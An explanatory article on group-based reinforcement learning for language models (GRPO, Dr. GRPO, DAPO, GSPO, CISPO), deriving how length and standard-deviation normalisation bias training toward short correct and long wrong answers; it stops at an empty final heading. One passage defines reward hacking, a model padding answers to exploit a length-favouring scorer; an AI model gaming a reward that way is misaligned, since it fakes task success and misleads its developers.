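# Hidden objective biases in group-based reinforcement learning of language models

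## How group-based reinforcement learning trains a language model

Group-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods for improving a language model after it has learned to predict text. The model answers the same question several times, and a scoring procedure grades each answer. A training step then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the best-known of these methods, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), while training a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. DeepSeek used GRPO again for its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, and many variants of the method followed.

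The variants share one basic formula but differ in whether they divide by the length of an answer, whether they divide by the spread of the scores, and how far they let one round of training move the model. Some of these choices create preferences that nobody wrote into the scoring.

### The model and its reward

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To produce a response, the software draws one token from that distribution, appends it, runs the model again on the longer text, and stops when it draws an end marker. A complete response o to a prompt q therefore has a probability of its own, the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

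π(o | q) = π(o₁ | q) × π(o₂ | q, o₁) × π(o₃ | q, o₁, o₂) × …

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model a policy, so they denote it by π, and they write θ for its parameters, the numbers that training changes. The length of a response in tokens is |o|.

The score of a response is its reward R. For problems with a known answer, a short program can compute it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of 1 if the response contained the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. With this 0-or-1 reward, the expected reward on a prompt is the pass rate p, the probability that the current model answers that prompt correctly.

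Many tasks have no answer key, so a second network, the reward model, scores the responses. It is trained on pairs of responses in which people marked the better one. The usual training rule treats the difference between two scores as the log-odds that a person prefers the first response (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*). If the first response scores 2 and the second scores 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is about 73%. A reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and this limitation matters for one term of the GRPO formula.

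### The policy gradient and the baseline

The designer's stated objective is the expected reward, J(θ) = E[R(q, o)], averaged over prompts and over the responses that the model would give. To raise it, training needs the gradient: the direction in which to change θ. Nobody can sum over all possible responses, but a line of calculus gets round this. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, the gradient becomes an average over responses that the model itself samples:

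∇J(θ) = E [ R(q, o) × Σₜ ∇log π(oₜ | q, o₁ … oₜ₋₁) ]

This is the policy gradient. Each ∇log π term is the direction that makes one sampled token more likely in its context. The formula multiplies each direction by the reward of the whole response, sums the results over the response's tokens, and averages over sampled responses.

The estimate is correct on average but very noisy, and with rewards of 0 and 1 it never pushes a wrong answer down directly. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward. This leaves the expected gradient alone because the probabilities of all possible responses always add up to 1:

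E [ b × ∇log π(o | q) ] = b × Σₒ ∇π(o | q) = b × ∇1 = 0

A toy case shows how a baseline reduces variance. Suppose a model gives one-token answers, is right with probability 0.25, and has a single parameter, the log-odds of the right answer. Raising that parameter changes the log-probability of the right answer at a rate of 0.75 and that of the wrong answer at a rate of −0.25. With rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and no baseline, a sampled right answer contributes 0.75 to the gradient estimate and a wrong one contributes 0, for an average of 0.1875. With a baseline of 0.25, a right answer contributes 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 and a wrong one (−0.25) × (−0.25) = 0.0625. The average is still 0.1875, but the variance falls from 0.105 to 0.047. If the rewards were 11 and 10 instead of 1 and 0, the variance without a baseline would be about 21.7, and a baseline of 10.25 would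 reduce it to 0.047.

The proof has one condition: b may depend on the prompt but not on the response whose reward it corrects.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method that dominated language-model training before GRPO, gets its baseline from a second trained network, the critic, which predicts the future reward at every token. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for dropping the critic. It is typically about as large as the model, so it requires substantial memory and computation, and it is hard to train to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score. GRPO instead samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and uses the group's mean reward as the baseline. Shen and colleagues mention two other methods that don't use a critic. ReMax subtracts the reward of one response generated by always taking the most likely token, and RLOO compares each response's reward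 with the average reward of the others. In their account, GRPO differs from these methods because it also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

### The GRPO objective

For each prompt, GRPO maximises the following expression over a group of responses o₁ … o_G, which an earlier copy of the model, π_old, has sampled:

J(θ) = E [ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ { min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε) Aᵢ ) − β Dᵢₜ } ]

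ρᵢₜ = π(oᵢₜ) / π_old(oᵢₜ)

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / σ

Dᵢₜ = π_ref(oᵢₜ) / π(oᵢₜ) − log( π_ref(oᵢₜ) / π(oᵢₜ) ) − 1

The index i runs over responses and t over tokens, and π(oᵢₜ) stands for the probability of token t in response i given everything before it.

The advantage Aᵢ carries the reward into the update. It is positive for a response that beat its group and negative for one that fell short, and σ, the group standard deviation, sets its scale. Every token of a response gets the same advantage, including tokens that had nothing to do with the outcome. (*DeepSeekMath* also tried a version that scores each reasoning step and gives a token the sum of the normalised step rewards from there on.)

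The importance ratio ρᵢₜ is needed because sampling is slow, so training code often makes several updates per round of sampling. At the first update, π and π_old are the same model and every ratio is 1. At later updates, the ratio is the factor by which each token's probability has changed since sampling. The runs in *DeepSeekMath* made one update per round, so their ratios stayed at 1. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a run that made 16 updates per round. It sampled 16 responses to each of 512 prompts and used 512 responses for each update.

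Clipping limits how far those repeated updates can move a token's probability. With the common setting ε = 0.2, if a token in a correct response had probability 0.50 at sampling time, the updates push it up until its probability reaches 0.60. Past that point, the token's gradient is zero because the clipped branch is constant. For a negative advantage, the cut-off is a ratio of 0.8, or a probability of 0.40. If a token in a correct response has become less likely, say with a ratio of 0.7, the min selects the unclipped branch, so the gradient can still raise the token's probability.

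The KL penalty, the term with β, keeps the model close to a reference model π_ref, usually a copy from the start of training. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and Dᵢₜ estimates it from a single token. The estimate is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. For a token with probability 0.50 under the current model and 0.25 under the reference, it is 0.19. With the β of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty for that token is less than 0.01. The penalty makes most sense with a reward model, since it keeps the responses close to the text on which the reward model is accurate. Liu and colleagues argue that this is unnecessary with a rule-based checker, and they set β to zero.

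The sum over t adds up the per-token terms of a response. The factor 1/|oᵢ|, the length divisor, turns that sum into an average over the response, and 1/G averages over the group.

At the first update, where every ρ is 1, the whole expression apart from the KL term has the gradient

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) × (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / σ × Σₜ ∇log π(oᵢₜ)

The GRPO objective divides by the response length |oᵢ| and by the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards, while the policy gradient with a baseline does neither. Liu and colleagues derive the update from the expected reward and conclude that neither division belongs in it.

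### One group by hand

Suppose correct responses get a reward of 1 and incorrect ones get 0. If two responses in a group of eight are correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The correct responses' rewards are 0.75 above the mean and the others are 0.25 below, so the variance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875. The standard deviation σ is the square root of this, about 0.433. When rewards are 1 or 0 and k of the G responses are correct, σ simplifies to √(k(G−k))/G, which here gives √12/8 ≈ 0.433.

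The correct responses get an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73 and the incorrect ones −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantages of a group always add up to zero. Here, two advantages of +1.73 cancel six of −0.58, up to rounding. If the first correct response is 200 tokens long, each of its tokens has a weight of 1.73/(8 × 200), or about 0.0011, in the update. Each token of an incorrect response of the same length has a weight of about −0.0004.

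The checker in *DAPO* gives rewards of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, but the advantages stay the same. The mean becomes −0.5, and the deviations and σ all double, so dividing the deviations by σ still gives +1.73 and −0.58.

If all eight responses are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing about the prompt from the group, even though sampling it took as much computation as sampling any other.

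### The group mean and the leave-one-out baseline

The proof that a baseline does no harm required b not to depend on the response it corrects. The group mean breaks this condition, since each response's own reward is part of the mean. The damage turns out to be trivial. Write mᵢ for the mean reward of the other G − 1 responses, the leave-one-out baseline that RLOO uses. It does not involve response i, so it satisfies the condition. The group mean is a mixture of the two:

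mean(R) = ( Rᵢ + (G−1) mᵢ ) / G

Subtract this from Rᵢ and collect terms:

Rᵢ − mean(R) = ((G−1)/G) × (Rᵢ − mᵢ)

For a correct response in the group above, one of the other seven responses is correct, so Rᵢ − mᵢ = 1 − 1/7 = 6/7, and 7/8 of that is 0.75. For an incorrect response, two of the other seven are correct, which gives 7/8 × (0 − 2/7) = −0.25. Both values match those found by subtracting the group's mean reward.

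Subtracting the group mean thus gives the leave-one-out result, shrunk by the same factor for every response: 7/8 for a group of eight and 63/64 for the groups of 64 in *DeepSeekMath*. The expected direction of the update is correct, and its size is slightly too small. Liu and colleagues note in their version of this derivation that the learning rate can compensate for the difference in size. This applies only to the subtraction. The divisor σ also depends on the response's own reward, and it varies from group to group, so no single learning rate can compensate for it.

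### One template for the family

Because the variants differ mainly in how they weight tokens, one expression can hold most of them. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

J(θ) = E [ Σᵢ Σₜ αᵢₜ min( sᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(sᵢₜ, 1−ε_low, 1+ε_up) Aᵢ ) − β R(θ) ]

Here Aᵢ is only the reward minus the group mean, R(θ) is a penalty term such as the KL divergence (not the reward), sᵢₜ is the method's importance ratio, and the token weight αᵢₜ contains all the divisors. Where clipping is inactive, the gradient of each token's log-probability is multiplied by Aᵢ × αᵢₜ × sᵢₜ. In GRPO, αᵢₜ is 1/(G |oᵢ| σ). Fontana and colleagues fit ten published methods into this template by changing α, s and the penalty.

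Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which removes both the length divisor and σ, leaving α = 1/G. Their code divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed in a response, which affects all responses equally. Fontana and colleagues list a KL term for Dr. GRPO, but Liu and colleagues assume β = 0 throughout their paper.

DAPO keeps σ but replaces the per-response average with one average over all tokens in the group, so α = 1/(σ Σ|oᵢ|). It drops the KL term on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. It also sets the two clipping limits separately, at 0.8 and 1.28, and discards groups whose responses all receive the same reward, sampling more prompts until the batch is full.

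GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) uses one importance ratio per response instead of one per token. This ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so three tokens with ratios 1.1, 1.0 and 1.21 give the response a ratio of 1.1. Clipping then applies to the whole response. *ACLArena* (2026) gives the usual reason for the change, which is that token ratios are noisy and the noise builds up over long responses. The GSPO gradient contains a factor 1/|oᵢ|, as *HISPO* (2026) shows explicitly, because differentiating the geometric mean over |oᵢ| tokens brings down its exponent 1/|oᵢ|. This factor does not appear in the objective as written in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), which divides the advantage by σ. The basic objective has no KL term, though *Thinkquel* (2025) notes that one can add it.

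CISPO comes from the MiniMax-M1 model. In Fontana and colleagues' table, it uses DAPO's token average and σ and has no KL term. Its importance ratio multiplies log π and is treated as a constant, so no gradient flows through it. Since ∇ρ = ρ ∇log π, this gives the same gradient as an ordinary ratio wherever no clipping takes place.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) revises DeepSeek's own formula. It keeps the length divisor, drops σ, and adds a mask that ignores a response with a negative advantage once the current model has drifted too far from the one that sampled it. It also multiplies the KL term Dᵢₜ by the importance ratio ρ, because the original term can produce very large gradients for tokens that are much more likely under the reference model than under the current one. If π_ref is 100 times π, the gradient of the original Dᵢₜ raises the token's probability with a weight of 99, and the weight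 grows without limit as π shrinks. With the extra factor, the weight becomes ρ × log 100, or 4.6 when ρ is 1. The DeepSeek team also found that a weak KL penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics.

| Method | Length treatment | Divides by σ | Importance ratio | KL term | As described in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (2024) | Each response divided by its own length | Yes | Per token, clipped | Yes, β = 0.04 | *DeepSeekMath* |
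| Dr. GRPO (2025) | Same constant for all responses | No | Per token, clipped | None | Liu and colleagues |
| DAPO (2025) | Divided by all tokens in the group | Yes | Per token, clipped at 0.8 and 1.28 | None | *DAPO* |
| GSPO (2025) | Own length, through the exponent of the ratio | Yes | One per response, clipped | None; optional | *HISPO*, *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, *Thinkquel* |
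| CISPO (2025) | Divided by all tokens in the group | Yes | Per token, as a fixed multiplier | None | Fontana and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 version (2025) | Each response divided by its own length | No | Per token, clipped, with a mask on stale negative responses | Yes, times the importance ratio; weak or none for mathematics | *DeepSeek-V3.2* |

### Methods in use in 2026

Training reports from 2026 show that at least GSPO and DAPO are in use. *ACLArena*, a September study of agents that learn several tasks one after another, uses GSPO as its only reinforcement-learning algorithm at every stage. *Glasseek* (2026), an October training recipe for search agents, bases its objective on GSPO. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), an open multimodal model for businesses, uses a modified version of DAPO. Its developers changed the method after finding it unstable on large mixture-of-experts models, which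 activate only some of their parts for each token. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2026) applies DAPO to a model that interprets very short video dramas.

Fontana and colleagues describe GRPO and its relatives as common in the training of reasoning models, and Shen and colleagues organise their June 2026 survey around GRPO. Dr. GRPO and CISPO are among the ten methods that Fontana and colleagues analyse, but this is evidence of interest in them, not of deployment. This evidence covers only developers who publish their losses. *DAPO* said in 2025 that the reports on OpenAI's o1 and on DeepSeek-R1 concealed key training details.

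A method's name also only roughly indicates the loss it uses. *DeepSeek-V3.2* still calls its algorithm GRPO after removing σ, and *Beyond Sparse Rewards* calls its algorithm DAPO but omits the step that discards unanimous groups.

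## What counts as a hidden objective

The stated objective of a training run is what its designer says it maximises, usually the expected reward J, which for right-or-wrong rewards is the average pass rate. The training code samples groups of responses, weights the responses and adds up their gradients, and the total may differ in direction from the gradient of J. If the expected update is the gradient of some function, that function is the implied objective. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, call it the surrogate reward and derive it for several methods from the weights each method gives to correct and wrong responses.

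Rejection sampling, a simpler method than GRPO, shows how an implied objective can slip in. The code samples responses to a prompt until it has a fixed number of correct ones, throws the wrong ones away, and averages ∇log π over those it kept. A correct response o appears among them with probability π(o)/p, so the expected update is

Σ (π(o)/p) ∇log π(o) = (1/p) Σ ∇π(o) = ∇p / p = ∇log p

where the sums run over correct responses. The method therefore climbs the logarithm of the pass rate, as Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, point out. Nobody wrote that logarithm into the reward, yet it gives a prompt with a pass rate of 1% fifty times the weight of a prompt with a pass rate of 50%.

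Some updates have no implied objective. If GRPO keeps its length divisor and drops σ, the expected update on a prompt is proportional to ∇E[R/|o|] − p ∇E[1/|o|]. Because p depends on the parameters, this expression is not, in general, the gradient of any function.

A hidden objective bias is a systematic preference in the updates that comes from the loss or the optimiser rather than the reward. The definition applies whether or not the updates imply an objective. The name comes from the title of a paper by Fontana and colleagues, who describe a mismatch between the reward and the training objective.

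### The test

The test for a loss averages its update over all the groups of fresh responses that the current model might produce. The loss passes if this expected update is a positive multiple of ∇J. The size of the multiple doesn't matter, because the learning rate can make up for it.

The responses must come from the current model because later updates reuse responses from an older copy, and clipping then removes the gradient of some tokens. The comparison must also use the gradient before the optimiser processes it. AdamW, the usual optimiser, rescales the gradient separately for each parameter, which would generally change the direction of even the exact ∇J. Any preference the optimiser adds needs a separate analysis.

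The multiple also has to be the same for every prompt. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses GRPO on one fixed prompt, without the length divisor, clipping or unanimous groups. In that setting, the expected update equals the ideal gradient times a positive factor that depends on the pass rate. A run with two prompts can therefore fail the test if their pass rates differ, even though a run with either prompt alone would pass.

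Suppose one prompt has a pass rate of 0.5 and another has 0.1. For large groups, GRPO's factor is 1/√(p(1−p)), which is 2 for the first prompt and 3.33 for the second. Suppose also that a small parameter change raises the first pass rate by 0.03 and lowers the second by 0.02. The sum of the pass rates goes up by 0.01, so the change increases J. GRPO multiplies each prompt's change by its factor, which gives 2 × 0.03 − 3.33 × 0.02 ≈ −0.007, so it pushes the model the other way.

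### Reweighted prompts, reweighted responses and noise

In that example, GRPO optimizes a different function of the pass rate. Its expected update has the form E[w(p) ∇p], where the weight w depends only on the model's pass rate p on the prompt. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares methods by this weight, which is 1 for expected reward, 1/p for the logarithm of the pass rate, and 1/√(p(1−p)) for GRPO. The weight changes how much each prompt contributes to the update, but it doesn't favor any correct response to a prompt over another.

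A loss can also favour some responses to a prompt over others with the same reward. For example, it may give two correct responses different weights because one is longer. No function of the pass rate can describe this preference, because the pass rate counts all correct responses equally.

A noisy update has no bias if it is right on average. For example, leaving out the baseline makes the gradient estimate noisier but doesn't change its average. Noise can waste samples or spoil a run by chance, but it doesn't favour any kind of response, because the errors average to zero over the groups that the model could sample.

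### Four cases

**Subtracting the group mean does not introduce a hidden objective.** It gives the unbiased leave-one-out result, scaled down by the same factor for every prompt. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) set aside the length divisor and conclude that dividing by σ is the step that changes the objective. Thrampoulidis and colleagues also describe the σ-normalised update as biased.

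**Doubling all rewards passes if there is no KL penalty.** Without division by σ, every advantage doubles, so the expected update doubles too and still points along ∇J. (With division by σ, the doubling cancels and nothing changes.) With a KL penalty, the reward term doubles but the penalty stays the same size, so the update's direction can change. If the reward pushes a parameter up with strength 0.10 and the penalty pushes it down with strength 0.15, the parameter falls. After the doubling, the upward push is 0.20 and the parameter rises.

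**Dividing by length changes the direction of the update.** Suppose a model can give only three responses to a prompt: a correct one of 100 tokens, a correct one of 200 tokens and a wrong one of 100 tokens. Their probabilities are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and each has its own adjustable log-score (a logit). The gradient of the pass rate with respect to the logits is (0.125, 0.125, −0.25), so following it raises the logits of both correct responses equally. If the loss divides each response's term by its length in hundreds of tokens, the expected update becomes (0.141, 0.078, −0.219). The short correct response's logit now rises 1.8 times as much as the long one's, so the update is no longer proportional to the gradient of the pass rate.

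**A reward model's bias toward long answers does not count as a hidden objective.** Suppose the reward model adds half a point to an answer for every extra hundred tokens, regardless of quality. An unbiased loss will follow the gradient of that reward, so the trained model will ramble because of a fault in the reward rather than in the loss.

The model in the last case has a badly specified reward, meaning the score doesn't measure what the designer wanted. This is a common risk outside mathematics and programming. The RLHF Book, a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, traces that method to problems whose goals are hard to specify, such as people's preferences. A reward model only approximates those preferences.

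In reward hacking, a model exploits a flawed reward by producing responses that score well without doing the task, such as an answer padded with repetition when the scorer favors length. A hidden objective bias can occur even when the reward has no flaw. For example, a right-or-wrong reward doesn't depend on length, but the length divisor in the training objective still weights short and long responses differently.

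A badly specified reward and a hidden objective in the loss can produce the same behavior, and one run can have both. They need different fixes, since a better reward model won't remove a divisor from the loss. To check the reward, a developer can score pairs of equally good short and long answers. If the scores match, the reward isn't the source of a length preference on answers like those.

### Davis and Recht's argument for a shared optimum

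If a loss fails the test only by reweighting prompts, does it matter? Davis and Recht give a reason to think that it might not. They consider methods that sample several responses and weight each one according to whether it is correct and how many of the others are correct. Every such method climbs an objective of the form

J_h(θ) = E[ h(p) ]

for some function h of the pass rate. Plain policy gradient has h(p) = p. Rejection sampling has an h close to log p, and GRPO without the length divisor has one close to arcsin √p. All three functions increase with p.

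The argument has three premises:

1. The function h is monotone, so a higher pass rate on a prompt always gives a higher value of h.
2. The model can represent any distribution over answers, so it can be right every time on every prompt at once.
3. Training reaches the global maximum of J_h.

No prompt can contribute more than h(1), so the average can't exceed h(1). By premise 2, some model reaches this bound by putting all its probability on correct answers. By premise 3, training finds such a model. The optimum is therefore a pass rate of 1 on every prompt, whichever h is used.

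Davis and Recht compare the choice between GRPO and plain policy gradient to the choice between log loss and hinge loss for training a classifier. Both losses lead to a classifier that separates the classes when a straight boundary can do so, and neither loss is best for every task. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h over the plain pass rate, but they say that h may affect how optimisation proceeds and that its effect is hard to guess when there are several questions.

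### Training stops early

Real runs end after a fixed number of steps, well short of a global maximum, so the choice of h affects how far each prompt's pass rate rises. Suppose a single prompt has a pass rate of 1%, controlled by one logit, and training applies exact expected updates with a small fixed learning rate. If maximizing log p takes 100 steps to reach a pass rate of 50%, maximizing 2 arcsin √p takes about 350 steps and maximizing p takes about 1,900. All three would eventually approach 100%, but after 500 steps of maximizing p, the pass rate would still be close to 1%.

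*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports experiments on this point. Its method, MaxRL, divides the centred reward by the group's mean reward instead of σ, and its implied objective approaches log p as the group grows. That objective is monotone in the pass rate, so by Davis and Recht's argument, it should have the same optimum as the objectives of GRPO and RLOO. The researchers trained a network of about 3 million parameters to solve mazes, using 9,000 updates and a supply of a million mazes. RLOO with 128 attempts per maze did worse on new mazes than MaxRL with 4, and GRPO with 128 did worse than MaxRL with 16.

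They also trained a 360-million-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for up to 50 passes through the data. RLOO and GRPO reached their best accuracy after about 10 passes. MaxRL improved more slowly at first, but overtook them at about 30 passes and finished with higher accuracy, so stopping after 10 passes would have made it look worse than both.

The method's inventors ran these tests themselves, and the scores come from problems outside the training set. The GSM8K result therefore reflects overfitting as well as the speed of optimisation, and the shared-optimum argument does not cover overfitting. This is less of a concern for the maze result because there were so many training mazes. Together, the two results are good evidence that objectives with the same theoretical optimum can produce different models after a realistic amount of training.

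### Prompts share parameters

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, and its capacity is finite. An update that helps with geometry may hurt algebra, and there may be no setting of the parameters that solves every prompt. If there is none, Premise 2 fails and the optimum itself can depend on h.

Suppose a model has two possible settings. One gives pass rates of 50% and 2% on two prompts, and the other gives 25% on both. The stated objective, the average pass rate, is higher for the first setting, at 26% against 25%. GRPO's implied objective sums h(p) = 2 arcsin √p over the prompts and is higher for the second setting, at 2.09 against 1.85. Even a perfect optimiser would therefore produce a different model depending on which objective it maximised.

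Some designers may want the second model. The preference is still hidden if they asked for the highest average pass rate and didn't know that dividing by σ changed the goal.

### The reward leaves correct answers tied

Even if all three premises hold, many different models are optimal. Davis and Recht require only that the total probability of correct answers is 1. A model that always gives the same terse proof meets this requirement, and so does one that alternates between ten different proofs. According to *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026), training with a right-or-wrong reward raises the total probability of correct answers but does not constrain how that total is divided among them. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) makes a similar distinction, measuring correctness separately from diversity among correct solutions.

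The usual reward of 1 for any correct answer cannot specify a mixture of short and long answers. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sought this mixture on mathematics problems by using several reward functions, each of which rewarded only correct answers within its own length range. The method matched the overall correctness of ordinary policy-gradient training while producing answers in all the specified length ranges.

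When responses earn the same reward, the reward does not counteract a small preference among them in the loss. The length divisor is one source of such a preference, and Davis and Recht's result does not cover it because their weights depend only on which responses are correct. In the three-response example, the two correct answers start out equally likely, and they stay equally likely if training follows the exact gradient of the pass rate in small steps. With the length divisor, the short answer has about 63% of the two correct answers' total probability by the time the pass rate reaches 90%, and about 81% when it reaches 99%. Both versions approach a pass rate of 100%, so a test that records only accuracy would eventually give them the same score.

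## Response length: how averaging over tokens creates a preference

GRPO's length divisor favours short correct answers over long ones, as the previous section showed. It also favours long wrong answers over short ones.

### The reward that the length divisor implies

Leave σ aside for now, since it multiplies a whole group by the same number. At the first update after sampling, the expected update on one prompt is proportional to

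E [ (R − p)/|o| × ∇log π(o | q) ]

The pass rate p can replace the group mean for any group size, because subtracting the mean amounts to subtracting the leave-one-out baseline, which equals p on average.

The policy gradient has the same form, with R in place of (R − p)/|o|. GRPO without σ therefore updates the model as if each response earned

(1 − p)/|o| if it is correct, and −p/|o| if it is wrong,

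with p held at its current value. Suppose p is 0.25. A correct response earns 0.75/200 = 0.00375 if it is 200 tokens long, but only 0.00075 if it is 1,000 tokens long. A wrong response loses 0.00125 at 200 tokens and 0.00025 at 1,000. Liu and colleagues pointed out both halves of this pattern when they proposed Dr. GRPO.

*Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) studies a vision model that has to report many objects in one image, so a shorter response contains fewer objects. If two responses have the same advantage and one is half as long, dividing by length gives each token in the shorter one twice the weight. Early in training, shorter responses were also more likely to have a positive advantage. The paper concludes that dividing by length pushes the model towards reporting fewer objects, and it divides by a constant instead.

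### A wrong answer that becomes more likely

The divisor can even raise the probability of a wrong response. Suppose a model can give three responses to a prompt, and the first token completely determines the rest. The correct response has 400 tokens and a probability of 0.10. The two wrong responses have 100 and 1,000 tokens, and each has a probability of 0.45.

The pass rate is 0.10, so with lengths in hundreds of tokens, the correct response earns 0.9/4 = 0.225. The short wrong response earns −0.1/1 = −0.1 and the long wrong one −0.1/10 = −0.01. The average over the model's responses is

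0.10 × 0.225 − 0.45 × 0.1 − 0.45 × 0.01 = −0.027

A policy-gradient step raises the logit of any response that scores above the average. The long wrong response scores −0.01, which is above the average of −0.027, so its logit goes up. The table shows the resulting changes in probability for one small step, where only the signs and the ratios within a column matter.

| Response | Probability | Implied reward | Change with the length divisor | Change with equal token weights |
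|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 400 tokens | 0.10 | +0.225 | +3.4 | +12.2 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | 0.45 | −0.100 | −10.8 | −6.1 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0.45 | −0.010 | +7.4 | −6.1 |

With the divisor, the long wrong response gains more than twice as much probability as the correct one. With equal token weights, the implied rewards are 0.9, −0.1 and −0.1, and both wrong responses lose the same amount.

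The effect is temporary. If training continues in small exact steps, the probability of the long wrong response rises from 45% to about 55%, then starts to fall once the pass rate reaches about 22%. By then, the average response has grown from 535 tokens to about 660. With equal token weights, the probability of each wrong response would have fallen to 39% at the same pass rate, and the average length would have dropped slightly, to about 520 tokens. A developer watching the run with the divisor would see accuracy and length rise together, even though the longest response is always wrong.

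### GRPO against Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model from Alibaba. They trained it with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO on questions from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. They tracked the performance of both runs on five mathematics benchmarks: AIME 2024, AMC, MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

In both runs, responses grew longer as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing even when the reward was improving only slowly, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On the benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were substantially shorter than the GRPO model's. Liu and colleagues present the comparison as training curves and report that Dr. GRPO improves token efficiency while maintaining reasoning performance.

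This fits the derivation well, since the divisor reduces the per-token penalty on long wrong answers. The experiment doesn't isolate the divisor, though, because Dr. GRPO also removes σ. The divisor is the more likely cause, since σ affects length only indirectly, by changing which prompts count most.

The same paper is better known for a larger run, in which Dr. GRPO brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 43.3% on AIME 2024 (13 of 30 problems) after 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs. There is no matching GRPO run to compare it with, so the result can't show what the divisor does.

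Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model that is initially weak at mathematics. Dr. GRPO alone raised its average benchmark score only from 3.3% to 6.8%. After further pretraining on mathematical text, Dr. GRPO raised the score from 6.0% to 14.8%, and a second version, also pretrained on questions joined to their answers, reached 20.7%. With GRPO, Llama's accuracy and response length rose together, which could easily be mistaken for a sign that long reasoning had emerged there too. Much of the growth in length disappeared with Dr. GRPO.

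The length divisor is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues inspected the PPO loss in five open codebases (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) and found that all five divided by response length, although the PPO objective doesn't. They suspect that the division came from pretraining code, which packs text into blocks of a fixed size. Averaging over a block divides by a constant and keeps the numbers stable, but in reinforcement learning the same code divides by a length that varies between responses. Two of the five projects had reported that responses grew longer under PPO. Because their code also divided by length, those results don't show that the growth is independent of GRPO's formula.

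### Longer answers and better reasoning

As the three-response example shows, length can grow along with accuracy even when long answers are no better, so growing length is not a reliable sign that a model is learning to reflect on its work. Many people interpreted it that way in R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, and whose responses grew longer throughout training.

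The divisor can't easily explain all of the growth in R1-Zero's responses, however. Liu and colleagues compared its responses to 500 MATH questions with those of its base model. The average correct response grew from 621 to 4,965 characters and the average wrong one from 1,039 to 8,206. Both became about eight times as long. The divisor favours short correct answers, so something else must have lengthened them. Longer reasoning may have helped the model reach correct answers, or habits that training preserved in wrong answers may have spread to correct ones. Wrong responses were about 1.7 times as long as correct ones before and after training. Liu and colleagues suggest that hard questions draw both longer responses and more mistakes, which would produce such a gap with any loss.

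They also sampled 100 responses per question from R1-Zero and separated those that contained self-reflection from those that didn't. In nearly half the cases, the reflective responses were no more accurate.

Direct attempts to change response length support the same conclusion. Xiao, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning*, trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL on geometry problems with rewards that favoured either longer or shorter correct answers. Response length changed a lot, but accuracy changed only a little.

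Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) give the most detailed measurements in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. They trained three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters with length penalties of various strengths. In most settings, accuracy rose with average length up to some point and then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with responses of about 6,600 tokens under the best penalty, and 19.5% with responses of over 12,000 tokens and no penalty. But on AIME 2025, the hardest of their mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base improved all the way to their longest responses.

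Nohara and colleagues found two opposite effects behind the peak. As responses got longer, the model's most frequent answer to a question was correct more often, but a larger share of individual responses gave an answer other than the most frequent one. Past the peak, the second effect outweighed the first.

The unpenalised run on Qwen3-4B-Base used DAPO's averaging, which has no per-response divisor. Its responses still grew well past the best length, so removing the divisor does not guarantee that responses will stop growing at a useful length.

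### Other ways to average over tokens

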